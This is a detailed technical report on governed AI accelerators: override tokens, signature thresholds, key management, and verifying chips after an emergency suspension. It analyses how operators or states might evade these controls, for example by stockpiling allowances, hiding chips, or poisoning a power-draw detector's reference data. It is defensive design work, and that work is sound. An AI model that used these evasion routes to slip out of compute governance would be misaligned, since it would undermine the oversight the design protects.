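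Petrie's off-switch design gives the chip a usage allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on. A valid licence increases it by a set amount, and each operation reduces it by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops. His earlier firmware design counts clock cycles, and its example licence covers 10¹⁵ of them. At two billion cycles per second, that licence would last about 5.8 days, and a 72-hour suspension would need about 5.2 × 10¹⁴ cycles.

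For overrides, counting clock cycles seems better than counting operations. If the chip counted only operations, an operator could accept a suspension during a real emergency, leave the chip switched on but idle, and save the allowance for a training run months later. An allowance measured in cycles keeps running down while the chip is idle. An operator who slowed the clock could stretch the override over more days, but would get no more computation from it. Someone might also tamper with the meter, so Petrie proposes taking several measurements and discarding the remaining allowance if they disagree.

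In both designs, the chip loses its allowance when the power goes off. That is a sensible default for a suspension, but an honest operator in a disaster area with unreliable power would need a new token after every outage. To keep the unused allowance, the chip would need memory that it can update but the operator can't. The extra hardware is probably worth having for licence extensions, where an attacker gains less.

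Override tokens need much of the same machinery as ordinary licences. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) divides any licensing system into licences, meters and throttling actions. It gives the commercial example of Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock certain chip functions. A governed chip that already meters its licences could use the same meter for overrides, which would reduce the amount of new code that could contain errors.

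### One token for 20,000 chips

After a bad update, an operator might need overrides for a whole fleet. A single token that every chip accepts is perhaps tolerable for one short licence extension, but not for a suspension. It would be the quickest solution, since the key holders would sign once and nobody would have to collect challenges. But it can't contain each chip's fresh random number, so an operator could use it on chips that never had a fault, and could reuse it later unless every chip kept a permanent record. If it leaked, it would work on every chip in the fleet.

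Separate tokens avoid these problems, but for 20,000 chips, each key holder would have to sign 20,000 times. At one minute per approval, that would take 333 hours. In practice, the key holders would let a machine sign the tokens in bulk and might pay little attention to what they were approving.

With a hash tree, the key holders sign only once and each chip still gets a token that works nowhere else:

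1. The operator collects the identity and challenge of every locked chip.
2. Software hashes each chip's identity and challenge together, which gives 20,000 hashes. It joins these in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until a single hash remains, called the root.
3. The key holders sign the root together with the scope and expiry.
4. Each chip receives the signed root and the neighbouring hashes on the path from its own entry to the root.
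5. The chip hashes its own identity and challenge, combines the result with each neighbouring hash in turn, and checks that it arrives at the signed root.

Each level of pairing doubles the number of chips the tree can hold. Fourteen levels hold 16,384 chips and fifteen hold 32,768, so a fleet of 20,000 needs 15 hashes per chip, or 480 bytes at 32 bytes each. The paths for the whole fleet take up 9.6 megabytes, plus one signed message that all the chips share, whereas 20,000 separate tokens of Caliptra's size would take up 150 megabytes.

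The calculation is simple enough for code that runs very early in boot. Caliptra's boot ROM already does a similar calculation for one type of firmware signature, which includes a path of 15 hashes of 24 bytes each.

The tree also scales well. Petrie's off-switch design spreads thousands of small security blocks through each chip, and every block issues its own challenge. With 1,000 blocks per chip, the fleet would produce 20 million challenges, but the path would grow only from 15 hashes to 25. Each block would have to check its own path, though, so the blocks would probably need more circuitry than Petrie planned.

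If a chip issues a new challenge after the operator has compiled the list, it can't use its path and has to wait for the next batch. This is another reason for chips to keep their challenges through a restart.

The root is a short string of digits that doesn't show which chips are in the tree. Key holders should therefore ask for the full list of chips, compute the root themselves and compare the identities with a register of the operator's chips. Otherwise they might believe they were unlocking 20,000 chips when the tree contained 30,000.

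## Who holds the override keys

If one official holds all the keys that sign override tokens, one theft or bribe can unlock every governed chip, and the chips can all stay locked if that official is ill during an outage. Designers therefore divide the authority through k-of-n approval, in which at least k of the n key holders must sign. A high k makes theft harder but slows the response to an emergency. It also protects very little if the chip accepts another powerful message with fewer signatures.

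### How a chip counts signatures

Petrie and Aarne publish a short algorithm for approving firmware updates on a governed chip. The same steps would work for override tokens:

1. The chip computes a hash of the new firmware.
2. It goes through the submitted signatures and skips any from a signer who is not on its authorised list.
3. It skips any further signature from a signer it has already counted.
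4. It checks each remaining signature against that signer's public key and counts the signer if the check passes.
5. It accepts the update as soon as the count reaches k. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update.

The check for duplicates compares signers' names, so the manufacturer has to make sure that no two names on the list share a public key. Otherwise, one holder could sign twice.

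Different changes can require different numbers of signatures, k. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a parameter within a fixed range. In the published algorithm, the signatures cover only the firmware's hash, and k is a separate input. A chip with several thresholds would have to determine the type of change from the signed content. If it relied on a label supplied by the sender, an operator could label a complete rewrite as a small adjustment.

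### Attackers choose the lowest threshold

Suppose a new ruleset needs signatures from five of seven key holders, but any two can suspend the rules in an emergency so that hospitals don't lose their computers. An attacker who wants unrestricted chips will then steal two keys and ignore the update process, so the scheme is only as strong as its two-key override.

Key holders lose keys, so there has to be a way to replace them, but the replacement process can create a less obvious weakness. Suppose there are seven key holders and any three can approve a replacement. Those three could declare the other four keys lost, appoint their friends, and then sign anything with all seven. Changing the list of signers should therefore require at least as many signatures as the most powerful action those signers can authorise.

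Parameters need similar care. If a small majority may raise the limit on training computation a thousandfold, it can in effect suspend the rule. Repeated use can also make a weak override strong. Three holders who may extend a licence by three days could do so every three days for years. The chip could add up the extensions since its last ordinary licence and require more signatures once they total more than, say, two weeks.

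A low signature threshold is reasonable for an override that would give an attacker little. A short licence extension could need fewer signatures than a suspension (both are in section 5), because the extension leaves the current rules in force.

### The trade-off with seven holders

Suppose each of seven key holders has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency and a 2% chance of being compromised, and all of these events are independent. The probability that exactly i holders are unreachable is C(7, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁷⁻ⁱ, where p is 10% and C(7, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from seven. The same formula with p equal to 2% gives the probability that exactly i holders are compromised.

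A three-of-seven scheme can't assemble its signatures only if five or more holders are unreachable. If each holder independently has a 10% chance of being unreachable, the probability of this is about 0.02%, nearly all of it from the case of exactly five (21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² ≈ 0.00017). An attacker succeeds if three or more holders are compromised. If each holder independently has a 2% chance of being compromised, the probability of this is about 0.03%, mostly from the case of exactly three (35 × 0.02³ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.00026). The same calculation for other thresholds gives the following figures.

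| Signatures needed | Chance that honest holders can't assemble them | Chance that an attacker can |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | 0.0006% | 1 in 127 |
| 3 of 7 | 0.02% | 1 in 3,800 |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 1 in 187,000 |
| 5 of 7 | 2.6% | 1 in 15 million |
| 6 of 7 | 15% | 1 in 2.3 billion |
| 7 of 7 | 52% | 1 in 780 billion |

Requiring five signatures instead of three makes a failed emergency response about 150 times more likely and a successful attack about 4,000 times less likely. Five looks like the better choice for a suspension, because a key holder who can't be reached at first can usually be reached later, while nobody can undo a training run on unlocked chips.

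Four is the lowest threshold at which any two groups of signers must share at least one key holder. With a threshold of three, two groups with no member in common could sign contradictory orders. With four, at least one holder would have signed both orders and could be asked to explain.

These figures describe a single moment. If thieves have a 2% chance each year of copying any given key unnoticed, and nobody replaces the keys, each key has an 18% chance of having been copied after ten years. An attacker would then have a 12% chance of meeting a threshold of three keys and a 0.3% chance of meeting a threshold of five. Holders should therefore replace their keys regularly, even when they have no reason to suspect a theft.

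### When the holders are not independent

The very small probabilities in the table assume that each holder's key is compromised independently, which is hard to achieve. Suppose all seven holders buy their signing devices from one supplier, and there is a 1% chance that the devices have a flaw that lets an attacker extract every key. The chance of a successful attack is then at least 1% at any threshold. For a five-of-seven threshold, that is about 150,000 times the chance shown in the table.

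A government can also put pressure on every key holder who lives in its country. If three of the seven holders live there, it can order all three to sign, which is enough to issue an override under a three-of-seven rule. Under a five-of-seven rule, three signatures are too few, but the government can block any override by ordering its three holders to refuse, because only four others remain.

Someone using threats to obtain an override will target the key holders with the weakest protection or the most to lose. Publishing the holders' names makes coercion easier, although it also makes the holders more accountable. A war or a large network failure that cuts chips off from their licences may well also cut off several of the people who could sign an override at once.

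Honest holders can also all make the same mistake. If all seven rely on the operator's own logs, which are weak evidence of a disaster (see section 4), getting five honest signatures is about as easy as getting one. At least some holders need their own source of evidence, such as an inspector on site.

### How the internet's root key works

The internet's naming system, DNS, translates names into numerical addresses. A chain of digital signatures, starting from a single root key, protects its records from forgery. IANA, the body that coordinates the internet's names and numbers, sets out who may use that key in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025).

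The root key is held in tamper-resistant devices inside guarded facilities. To activate a device, three of seven "crypto officers" must insert their credentials one at a time during a planned ceremony. The officers must come from separate organisations unaffiliated with the operator or its main partners. All the smartcards have the same PIN, which IANA publishes in the policy, so security depends on controlling access to the cards.

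IANA has a separate arrangement for rebuilding the key after a loss. It keeps encrypted backups and divides the key that decrypts them into seven shares, any five of which are enough to reconstruct it. Nobody may hold the complete decryption key. IANA thus uses both thresholds worked out above and applies the higher one to the more dangerous act, since three officers can only operate the device, while five share holders could help to rebuild the root key outside it. Each share holder must prove every year that they still have their share, a check that finds lost shares but not secretly copied ones.

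IANA also limits the key to signing one type of record, and each signature is valid for at most 21 days.

The ceremonies suit a task that IANA can schedule months ahead. The policy requires the operator to be able to arrange a ceremony with at least 30 days' notice. If a fleet of 20,000 locked accelerators waited 30 days for an override, it would lose 14.4 million accelerator-hours.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) gives a quicker route for emergencies. If the crypto officers can't attend, the operator should postpone the ceremony or, if time allows, ask them to send the physical keys to their safe deposit boxes in tamper-evident packaging. If neither is possible before the current signatures expire, the operator's staff film the event, sign statements about it, and drill open the boxes.

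The real minimum number of crypto officers is therefore zero. Their keys make it hard for the operator to use the root key secretly, but don't stop the operator from using it. That is acceptable for DNS, where the operator has no obvious reason to sabotage its own system and anyone can examine the signatures it publishes. On a governed chip, a similar exception would set the lowest threshold in the scheme, and an attacker would try to create the conditions that trigger it.

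If every facility is unavailable, the operator can create a temporary root key elsewhere and publish it, and the people who run DNS servers can then choose to trust it. This wouldn't work for a governed chip, which accepts only the keys on its list.

In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IANA added a procedure for producing extra signatures in advance when staff or facilities might be unavailable for a long time. The operator stores these signatures securely and releases each one when it is due. The same precaution would suit a rule authority, which could sign several months of ordinary licences before an expected disruption and leave them with a trusted third party. To prevent stockpiling, the third party would have to keep each licence from the chips' operator until it was due.

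Cloud providers give simpler advice about emergency accounts, which let a customer back into its own systems when normal logins fail. Microsoft advises customers to keep at least two such accounts, avoid tying them to individual employees, store the credentials in separate secure places, and raise an alarm whenever someone uses one. Anyone with the credentials can usually act alone. The customer relies on noticing misuse quickly, which works because it owns the systems and can repair the damage. For governed chips, an alarm would be useful alongside k-of-n approval but would not adequately replace it.

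### When a holder loses a key

Requiring every holder to sign is the safest choice against theft, but a single lost key then makes the override unusable. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research divided the key for decrypting its online election results among three trustees and required all three to take part, so that no two could collude. One trustee irretrievably lost his key, and the association had to annul the election (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). It decided to repeat the vote with a threshold of two out of three, which tolerates one lost key but allows two trustees to collude.

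If a governed chip needs every holder's signature and one key is lost, the chip can never accept another ruleset unless its designers provided a way to replace keys without the missing holder. Any such method lowers the threshold, because the remaining holders could claim that a key was lost when its owner had refused to sign. A long public waiting period would help. If a replacement took effect only after 60 days, the supposedly missing holder could object with a signed message, and the chip would cancel the replacement. But the operator controls what reaches the chip and might withhold the objection, so the chip should also require recent signed confirmation from several other holders that no objection has arrived.

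### Keys and overrides that escaped

In 2016 Microsoft had to respond to a leaked override for Secure Boot on Windows devices. The override was a signed policy that Microsoft had created for debugging and testing, and Threatpost's *Microsoft Mistakenly Leaks Secure Boot Key* reports that the company published it by accident. Despite the headline, the leak was of the signed policy, not a signing key. Anyone who installed the policy could load software that was unsigned or that they had signed themselves.

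Microsoft (2016) classified the problem as a vulnerability that let attackers switch off code checks and blocked the affected policies in a July update. The two researchers who found the flaw had reported it in March. According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft apparently dismissed their work at first but later paid them a reward.

A second update followed in August. According to Redmondmag's *Windows PC Secure Boot Compromise* (2016), the researchers argued that blocking the policies would not fully work because an attacker could restore an earlier version of the Windows boot manager. The rollback problem from section 2 applies to this override too.

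A Microsoft spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the researchers' technique did not apply to desktop or business PCs and required both physical access and administrator rights on certain ARM devices. Microsoft's own bulletin, however, lists desktop and server editions of Windows as affected and describes either physical access or administrator rights as sufficient. It records no known attacks.

This leak might have happened even with more key holders, because the signature was genuine and five people might have approved a debugging policy as readily as one. Restricting each override to its intended device and time, as proposed in section 5, is better protection.

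The PKfail case involved a leaked platform key, the top key of Secure Boot on a PC. Its holder can change which software the machine trusts. AMI, the firmware supplier from section 4, generated test keys that its customers were supposed to replace, but many did not. Binarly's *PKFail* (2024) reports that hundreds of products used an AMI test key and that the private half of one such key had leaked, affecting millions of devices. The leaked file was encrypted, but with a four-character password, according to an account quoted in Schneier's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024).

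LABScon's *PKfail* (2024) shows how little it helps to remove a key from public view. Someone created an online repository containing the key in January 2023. The owner deleted it that May, and in June AMI had the remaining copies on the site taken down. By then the Internet Archive had a copy, and manufacturers were still releasing firmware with the key in 2024. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, directed users to each manufacturer's firmware updates and to a tool for replacing the key.

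Under k-of-n approval, a leak like PKfail would have given an attacker only one of the k signatures. But PKfail also involved a shared supplier. Competing manufacturers with no other connection trusted the same key because they had bought firmware from the same company. If all seven keyholders for a governed chip got their keys from one contractor, that contractor could produce all seven signatures, and the chip would accept them as coming from seven separate signers.

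### The case against built-in authority

Some security experts think nobody should create override keys at all. David Reber of Nvidia, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, rejects any hardware control that could disable a GPU without its user's knowledge and consent. He argues that a built-in control is a permanent flaw and a single point of failure that hackers would welcome. Medical scanners and air-traffic systems use GPUs, so a stolen control could do harm well outside AI laboratories. He distinguishes such controls from a phone's remote-wipe feature, which is optional and under the user's control. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips without restrictions, but the argument can still be judged on its merits.

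Reber's main precedent is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993. It gave users strong encryption but let the government obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government eventually abandoned it.

Several of the experts who had studied such schemes in 1997 returned to the subject when American and British leaders asked for access to encrypted messages. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys under doormats*, make three technical objections to "exceptional access":

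- It reverses good practice. Secure systems delete encryption keys straight after use, so that a later theft reveals nothing, while exceptional access requires someone to keep them.
- It adds complexity, which creates flaws that are hard to find. Police would normally use the access in secret, which makes thorough testing harder.
- It creates concentrated targets. Engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but police want access too quickly for either.

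Legal jurisdiction may be the greatest obstacle. If one government can demand access, others will demand it too, and a company would have to decide which to obey.

An override key for a governed chip lets the chip run and doesn't have to decrypt anyone's data. A thief who stole enough keys for a suspension could train a forbidden model but could not read a hospital's records. The objection about deleted encryption keys therefore mostly doesn't apply. It does apply fully to debug access, which is another reason to leave debug access out of the emergency system.

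However, an override is only necessary because somebody built a lock. Reber would presumably object to the lock more than to the spare key.

### Whether the designers' reply meets the objection

In the talk *flexHEG*, the researcher Davidad sets out requirements meant to distinguish governed chips from chips with backdoors. The authority may control which computations a chip runs, but must never gain a hidden way to read or alter the owner's data, even through later updates. It must disclose its policies, apart from some confidential material used in safety tests, and must have no "secret lever" for shutting an operator down. Changing the group that approves policies would itself need a quorum. Petrie and Aarne add that outsiders should be able to verify that the system works as its makers describe.

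An operator could read the rules, inspect the open-source code and see which signatures an override needs, which answers the charge of secrecy well. The arrangement would also largely remove the single point of failure, since one stolen key would not be enough to authorize an override.

All the signatures still pass through one piece of code on the chip, which makes that code a single point of failure. The flaws in Caliptra's debug unlock show how such code can go wrong. Davidad's answer to bugs is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification. He thinks a project by DARPA, the US military research agency, showed that software without exploitable bugs is possible. He is less confident about protecting hardware from physical attacks. A proof would also protect only against errors that the specification rules out. If the specification didn't require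 a token to match the chip's identity, a verified chip could still accept another chip's token.

The reply is weakest on speed. Davidad wants chips to be able to receive new policies perhaps every ten minutes, so that an authority could respond to an AI catastrophe. Five people in different countries can't properly review even one policy in that time. Either the keys would be online and machines would sign automatically, or very few people would decide. Both would create the concentrated targets that Abelson and colleagues describe.

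A partial solution is for the full group of key holders to review a small set of emergency policies in advance, such as a temporary halt to very large training runs, and let a smaller group activate one of them within minutes. The activated policy would expire after a day or two unless the full group renewed it. A thief with the smaller group's keys could still cause a short, disruptive shutdown, but could not write new rules or remove old ones. Overrides that loosen rules should stay with the full group, because an operator with an expired licence can usually wait some hours for five signatures, especially if a smaller group can grant a short extension in the meantime.

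Reber's complaint about a permanent control that the owner can't remove has no technical answer. Disclosure tells the owner about the control, and shared keys make it harder to abuse, but the owner still can't switch it off. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous unrestricted AI chips are. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* accepts this and expects major governments to adopt such a system only if they come to see some AI as about as dangerous as nuclear technology.

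### Rival states as co-signers

Governments would probably hold the keys for chips under an international agreement. In the treaty volume's basic scheme, a small set of major states or blocs must all sign any new ruleset, and smaller states could share one key. No state could then impose rules on the others, but the most risk-tolerant state would decide how strict the rules could be.

The volume also considers requiring k of n votes, with perhaps several votes for each state. A state's representatives would probably vote together, so seven votes divided among three states would in effect have only three holders, and the table above would greatly overstate their independence. Blocking a change takes n − k + 1 votes, which is three under a five-of-seven rule. A state with fewer might find the others using the rules against it, for example by slowing down a type of chip that it mainly uses.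 The volume predicts that major states will insist on a veto for this reason.

Vetoes are dangerous because rulesets expire. If the approvers can't agree on the next version before the current one runs out, every chip locks down, even though nothing is broken. An approver could use the approaching deadline to demand concessions. The volume's most worrying case is a state that has secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips. It could refuse to sign the next version, which would shut down its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

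A veto also gives each approver leverage over repairs. If a faulty rule stops only one country's chips, that country urgently needs a corrected version, and any other approver can demand concessions before signing it. The states could reduce this leverage by agreeing beforehand that a majority may restore the previous ruleset for a short, fixed period after a fault.

The volume's remedy for deadlock is to let fewer approvers extend the life of the current ruleset. If a single signature is enough, no state can block an extension to force concessions from the others, but any state can secretly extend old rules for its own data centres, the loophole described in section 2. If a majority must sign, a state needs accomplices to do this. But with only three approvers, a majority is two, and those two could refuse to extend until the third gave in to their demands.

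Other states could ask for attestations showing which version each chip runs, but a state might claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. The volume also suggests keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and won't sign conflicting versions, though it leaves the details to future research. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature is itself proof that a state signed something, but proving that a state has not signed something would probably need evidence from every device that holds a copy of its key. A state with one undeclared copy could still sign in secret.

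Some people might welcome the veto because it would ensure that frontier AI development continued only with the consent of every major power. The volume suggests that this would be most feasible if research chips were separate from chips that serve users. A deadlock would then stop new training runs, while chips running finished models could continue under a baseline ruleset. But the first governed chips would probably lack a baseline, as section 2 explained. They would have to rely on extensions signed by a majority, which could continue only up to a set limit without a new agreement. When the states reached that limit, they would face the same deadlock again, with less time to resolve it.

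## Returning the chip to governed operation and testing that recovery works

A chip can work again after an override without being back under its governance rules. For ordinary devices, Regenscheid limits recovery to restoring firmware and critical data. The people who rely on a governed chip also need to know that the override has ended and what the operator did during it.

The authority closes an override in five steps. It confirms through attestation what the chip is running, ends the override, replaces any exposed keys, accounts for the work done, and publishes what happened. The first attestation has to come before the override ends, because ending it may require a restart that erases evidence.

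### Confirming what the chip runs

Caliptra keeps two kinds of measurement (hashes of firmware and settings). The current measurement covers what is running now, and the cumulative measurement covers everything loaded since the last cold boot (a start from power-off). Whenever new firmware loads, Caliptra hashes the old cumulative value together with the new measurement and stores the result, so the final value depends on every version loaded and their order. A separate log lists the versions, and even the operator can store it safely because changing an entry would make the log disagree with the cumulative value.

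CHIPS Alliance explains how a verifier could check that a chip hasn't run a bad version, B, since its last cold boot. For a governed chip, the check would go as follows:

1. The authority sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip returns its log, its cumulative value, a signature over the random number, and a chain of certificates in which each layer of firmware vouches for the next.
3. The authority checks the chip's identity and compares each layer with a list of approved firmware. If B is running now, the authority rejects the reply, since B could be lying about the rest.
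4. The authority recomputes the cumulative value from the log and looks for B among the entries.
5. It checks the random number, to make sure the reply is new.

If B ran earlier, the log proves that it ran but not what it did. B could have altered other components' measurements, which Caliptra keeps in ordinary memory, but it couldn't have removed its own measurement from the cumulative value. A governed chip should also measure its ruleset and any override, so that the log shows a sequence such as "version 7, suspension, version 8".

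An operator could still run B, cut the power, start version 8 and present a clean log. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a way to check that a chip has had continuous power. The verifier sends the chip an encrypted password at boot, and the chip keeps it in memory and returns it later. A chip that has lost power can't return the password. Honest operators have power cuts too, so a missing password is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating.

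A valid attestation can also be false, as with CVE-2026-11835 (section 3), which let a chip report approved firmware while running other code. The authority therefore needs evidence beyond the chip's own report. It could submit a sample job that the current rules forbid. The chip fails the test if it runs the job, even if its attestation is valid. If it rejects the job, it is probably enforcing the rules, but malicious firmware might recognise the sample and reject it just to pass the test.

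### Ending the override

Once the authority has the first attestation and the chip's record of the override, the chip should restart under its normal ruleset and sign a second attestation. Caliptra already requires a cold boot to leave debug mode, and the certificate of a chip that is still in debug mode carries a "DEBUG" flag. A governed chip could have a flag for each type of override. The override has ended when the flag is gone, the attestation shows the normal ruleset, and the chip rejects a forbidden job.

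The authority also has to count the chips. Suppose key holders suspended the rules on 20,000 accelerators for 72 hours and only 19,940 report back. The other 60 may be broken, or the operator may be hiding them. If their meters work, they ran without rules for at most 4,320 accelerator-hours in total, but nobody can confirm that. The authority should withhold their next licences until someone finds them.

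Unused tokens are easier to overlook. A chip that recovered before its token arrived still stores a valid challenge, so the operator could use the token months later. Every chip on the list should therefore discard its challenge and confirm this in its second attestation.

*Disaster Planning*, a chapter by Robinson, Noonan and colleagues on practice at Google, advises responders to set criteria for declaring an incident over while short-term recovery is still under way. Key holders could set these criteria even earlier, in the message that grants an override.

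### Replacing exposed keys

Signing a token doesn't expose a key that stays inside a tamper-resistant device. The software company Oracle, by contrast, describes three people together decrypting an emergency key, using it, and then creating a new one. Replacing the key makes sense because the decrypted key has been on a computer. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends changing emergency credentials every 90 days and whenever staff change.

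A governed chip may not have room for that many changes. If its fuses could hold ten replacement keys, using one every quarter would exhaust them in two and a half years. *Design for Recovery*, by Joyner, McCune and colleagues, describes a common solution in which the fuses protect only a small bootloader, and the bootloader manages further keys in rewritable storage.

They also suggest letting devices accept both the old and new keys for a while, so that a device that missed an update isn't locked out. If a thief has the old key, this overlap gives them longer to use it. With k-of-n approval, a short overlap is tolerable after one key is stolen, but not if the thief may have k keys. Spare chips stored for years in a warehouse will accept only the old keys, so their updates must also carry a signature from an old key.

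Debug access or a physical attack might expose the key that identifies the chip. Caliptra's factory identity is permanent, but an owner can burn fresh random data into two fuse slots to give the chip a new working identity. CHIPS Alliance warns that a thief with the original secret could vouch for a forged identity. An inspector should probably register a governed chip's new identity in person.

This step is complete when every chip's attestation lists the new keys and a test device with the same key list rejects a token signed with the old keys.

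### Accounting for the work done

A chip can record the token it accepted, the scope of the override, its cycle counts at the start and end, the number of operations it performed, and the other chips it exchanged data with. It may not be able to record the date, but the authority can use its own clock to limit when the override could have happened, because the override began after the key holders signed the token and ended before the chip answered the authority's new random number.

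To count computation across many chips, Petrie and Aarne propose that each accelerator restart with empty memory, a new session number and a count of zero. When it sends data to another accelerator, it includes a list of every contributing session and its count. The receiver adds any new sessions to its own list and keeps the higher count for any session on both lists.

The list prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, when the true figure is 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a list covering a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes.

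A fuller record would list every program the accelerator ran. A 72-hour suspension would produce about 2.6 gigabytes of logs per accelerator, or 52 terabytes for 20,000 accelerators, at Petrie and Aarne's rough estimate of 10 kilobytes per second. The operator could keep these logs on site and open them only if there is a dispute. Inspectors could also scan old logs again with better tools, so they might later catch an operator who fools today's check.

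An operator can show that no large forbidden training run took place by accounting for the chips' other work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes comparing the total declared and verified work with the chips' capacity, to show that too little is left over for a violation. The 72-hour suspension in section 5 provided 1.44 million accelerator-hours. If verified hospital work accounts for 1.2 million and recorded idle time for 200,000, then 40,000 are missing. Assuming 10¹⁵ useful operations per second on each accelerator, the gap amounts to about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, far below a training limit of 10²⁶. Even the whole suspension would provide only about 5 × 10²⁴. But a small gap can still matter, because the missing hours could have continued a training run that began elsewhere.

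Even an honest operator's declared computation may not match what its chips performed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ operations might take 1.5 × 10²⁵. An authority that accepts repeated operations as the explanation without checking could leave a third of the actual computation unexamined.

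Some facts can't be established by counting. The chip can record a hash of the data that enters it, but can't detect whether that data secretly contains the results of another training run. It also can't track where copies of a model went afterwards. If the guarantee processor was down during the override, there may be no internal record at all.

An outside sensor could fill part of that last gap. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 GPU and fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

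The reference recordings are the weak point. Adding 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold made the detector completely miss one kind of hidden training. Testing it with undisguised training didn't reveal the problem, because the detector still caught that. Inspectors should therefore make the recordings under supervision, before any emergency. Kimpson tested small models on a single GPU and didn't try an operator who adapts to the detector, so the sensor's readings are promising as extra evidence but can't yet replace the chip's own records.

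The accounting is finished when every chip has delivered a signed record and any gap is within a margin agreed beforehand. To make sure the records arrive, the authority could limit each chip's functions until the chip receives confirmation that its record was delivered, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes for certificates. The confirmation should acknowledge only delivery, so that the authority can't keep an operator's chips restricted throughout an argument about what the records mean.

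### Publishing the override

The published notice should give the scope of the override, the number of chips, the reason, the signatories, the amount of computation and anything still unexplained. States that depend on one another's compliance need this information even if the public doesn't receive all of it. Details of a security flaw can be withheld until it is repaired, but this shouldn't delay disclosure of the override.

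If each chip counts its overrides and includes the total in its attestations, other parties can compare that total with the notices the authority has published. If a chip reports three overrides and the authority has published notices for only two, one override was kept secret.

Microsoft recommends reviewing every use of an emergency account to decide whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse. The same three categories would suit override notices.

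### Rehearsing the repair

Google runs an annual disaster exercise in which staff deliberately break live systems. In *Weathering the Unexpected*, Krishnan (2012) reports that these exercises have caused accidental outages and some lost revenue, and advises organisations to start small and plan how to undo each test.

The undo procedure needs its own test before any exercise that relies on it. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an exercise in which engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred. Many other services failed within minutes, and the engineers' attempt to reverse the change failed. They restored access within an hour by another method they had already tested, and Google now requires thorough tests of the rollback procedure before such exercises.

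An operator of 20,000 accelerators might first lock test devices, then one server, and eventually a random 1% of the fleet. If all 200 chips in that sample recover, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1.5%, which could still mean nearly 300 failures across the whole fleet.

A small trial is also a poor test of repairing every chip at once. In another Google incident, faulty automation wiped the machines at many small sites. The system for reinstalling them couldn't handle thousands at a time. Most of the capacity was back within three days, but the last machines took a month or two. Operators of a governed fleet could test a mass repair safely by sending every chip a repair image to verify but not install. The chips would keep working while staff measured the load on the network and the repair servers.

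The people who approve repairs need practice too. In Google's first test of its emergency communications plan, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. More than 100 people joined the next time, but the line could hold only 40. In a simulated earthquake that disconnected headquarters, all the critical approvers for one system were there, and only they could appoint substitutes.

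Key ceremonies, described in section 6, let key holders practice signing but not deciding whether to sign. Robinson and colleagues recommend tabletop exercises, in which participants work through an invented incident. A typical exercise lasts an hour and has 10 to 20 decision points. For key holders, some of those decision points should be fraudulent requests, such as a list padded with chips that never failed.

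Staff should separately time how long it takes to notice the lockdown, find the cause, collect signatures, deliver the repair and obtain a good attestation. If they record only the total, they could miss a week's wait for signatures when the repair itself was very fast. They should also report the times for the slowest chips, since an average can look good while some chips are still locked.

### Testing that bad tokens fail

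A drill should also confirm that chips reject invalid tokens. Each test token should have only one defect. If a token names the wrong device and also lacks a signature, its rejection doesn't show that the chip checks the device identity.

The tokens proposed in section 5 contain an allowance instead of a calendar date, so expiry needs two tests. The chip should refuse a token for a challenge it has already discarded, and an accepted override should stop when its allowance runs out.

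The wrong-device test creates a risk because it requires a genuine token for another chip, and that token would work if anyone delivered it there. The other chip should therefore be a test device under the auditor's control.

### How drills can help an attacker

Suppose an operator holds four drills a year, and each one gives 200 production chips a 72-hour suspension. That creates 800 live tokens a year, which together allow 57,600 accelerator-hours without rules. Limiting each token to one minute would reduce the total to about 13 accelerator-hours.

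Frequent drills also create habits. Joyner and colleagues recommend regular compulsory practice and emergency procedures that resemble everyday ones, so that people under stress can rely on habit. This is good advice for recovery, which leaves the rules in force, but riskier for overrides, because a key holder who has signed many drill requests may sign the next one without reading it. Technicians could practise recovery every month, while key holders practise overrides once or twice a year, in drills that sometimes require them to refuse the request.

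Monitoring staff can develop a similar habit of ignoring alerts during tests. Microsoft advises customers to test emergency accounts at least every 90 days and to tell security monitoring staff beforehand. An attacker who learns the schedule could misuse an account during a test, when staff may ignore the alert. In one Google exercise, engineers used emergency credentials while the detection team checked that the correct alert fired and that the request was legitimate. For governed chips, monitoring staff should investigate every alert and dismiss it only if the chip's identity is on a signed list for that drill.

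Most drills should use test keys and test devices. Test devices accept only test keys, which production chips reject, so a stolen drill token is useless on the real fleet. Somebody has to check that production chips do reject test keys, because in the PKfail case (section 6) manufacturers shipped products that still trusted one.

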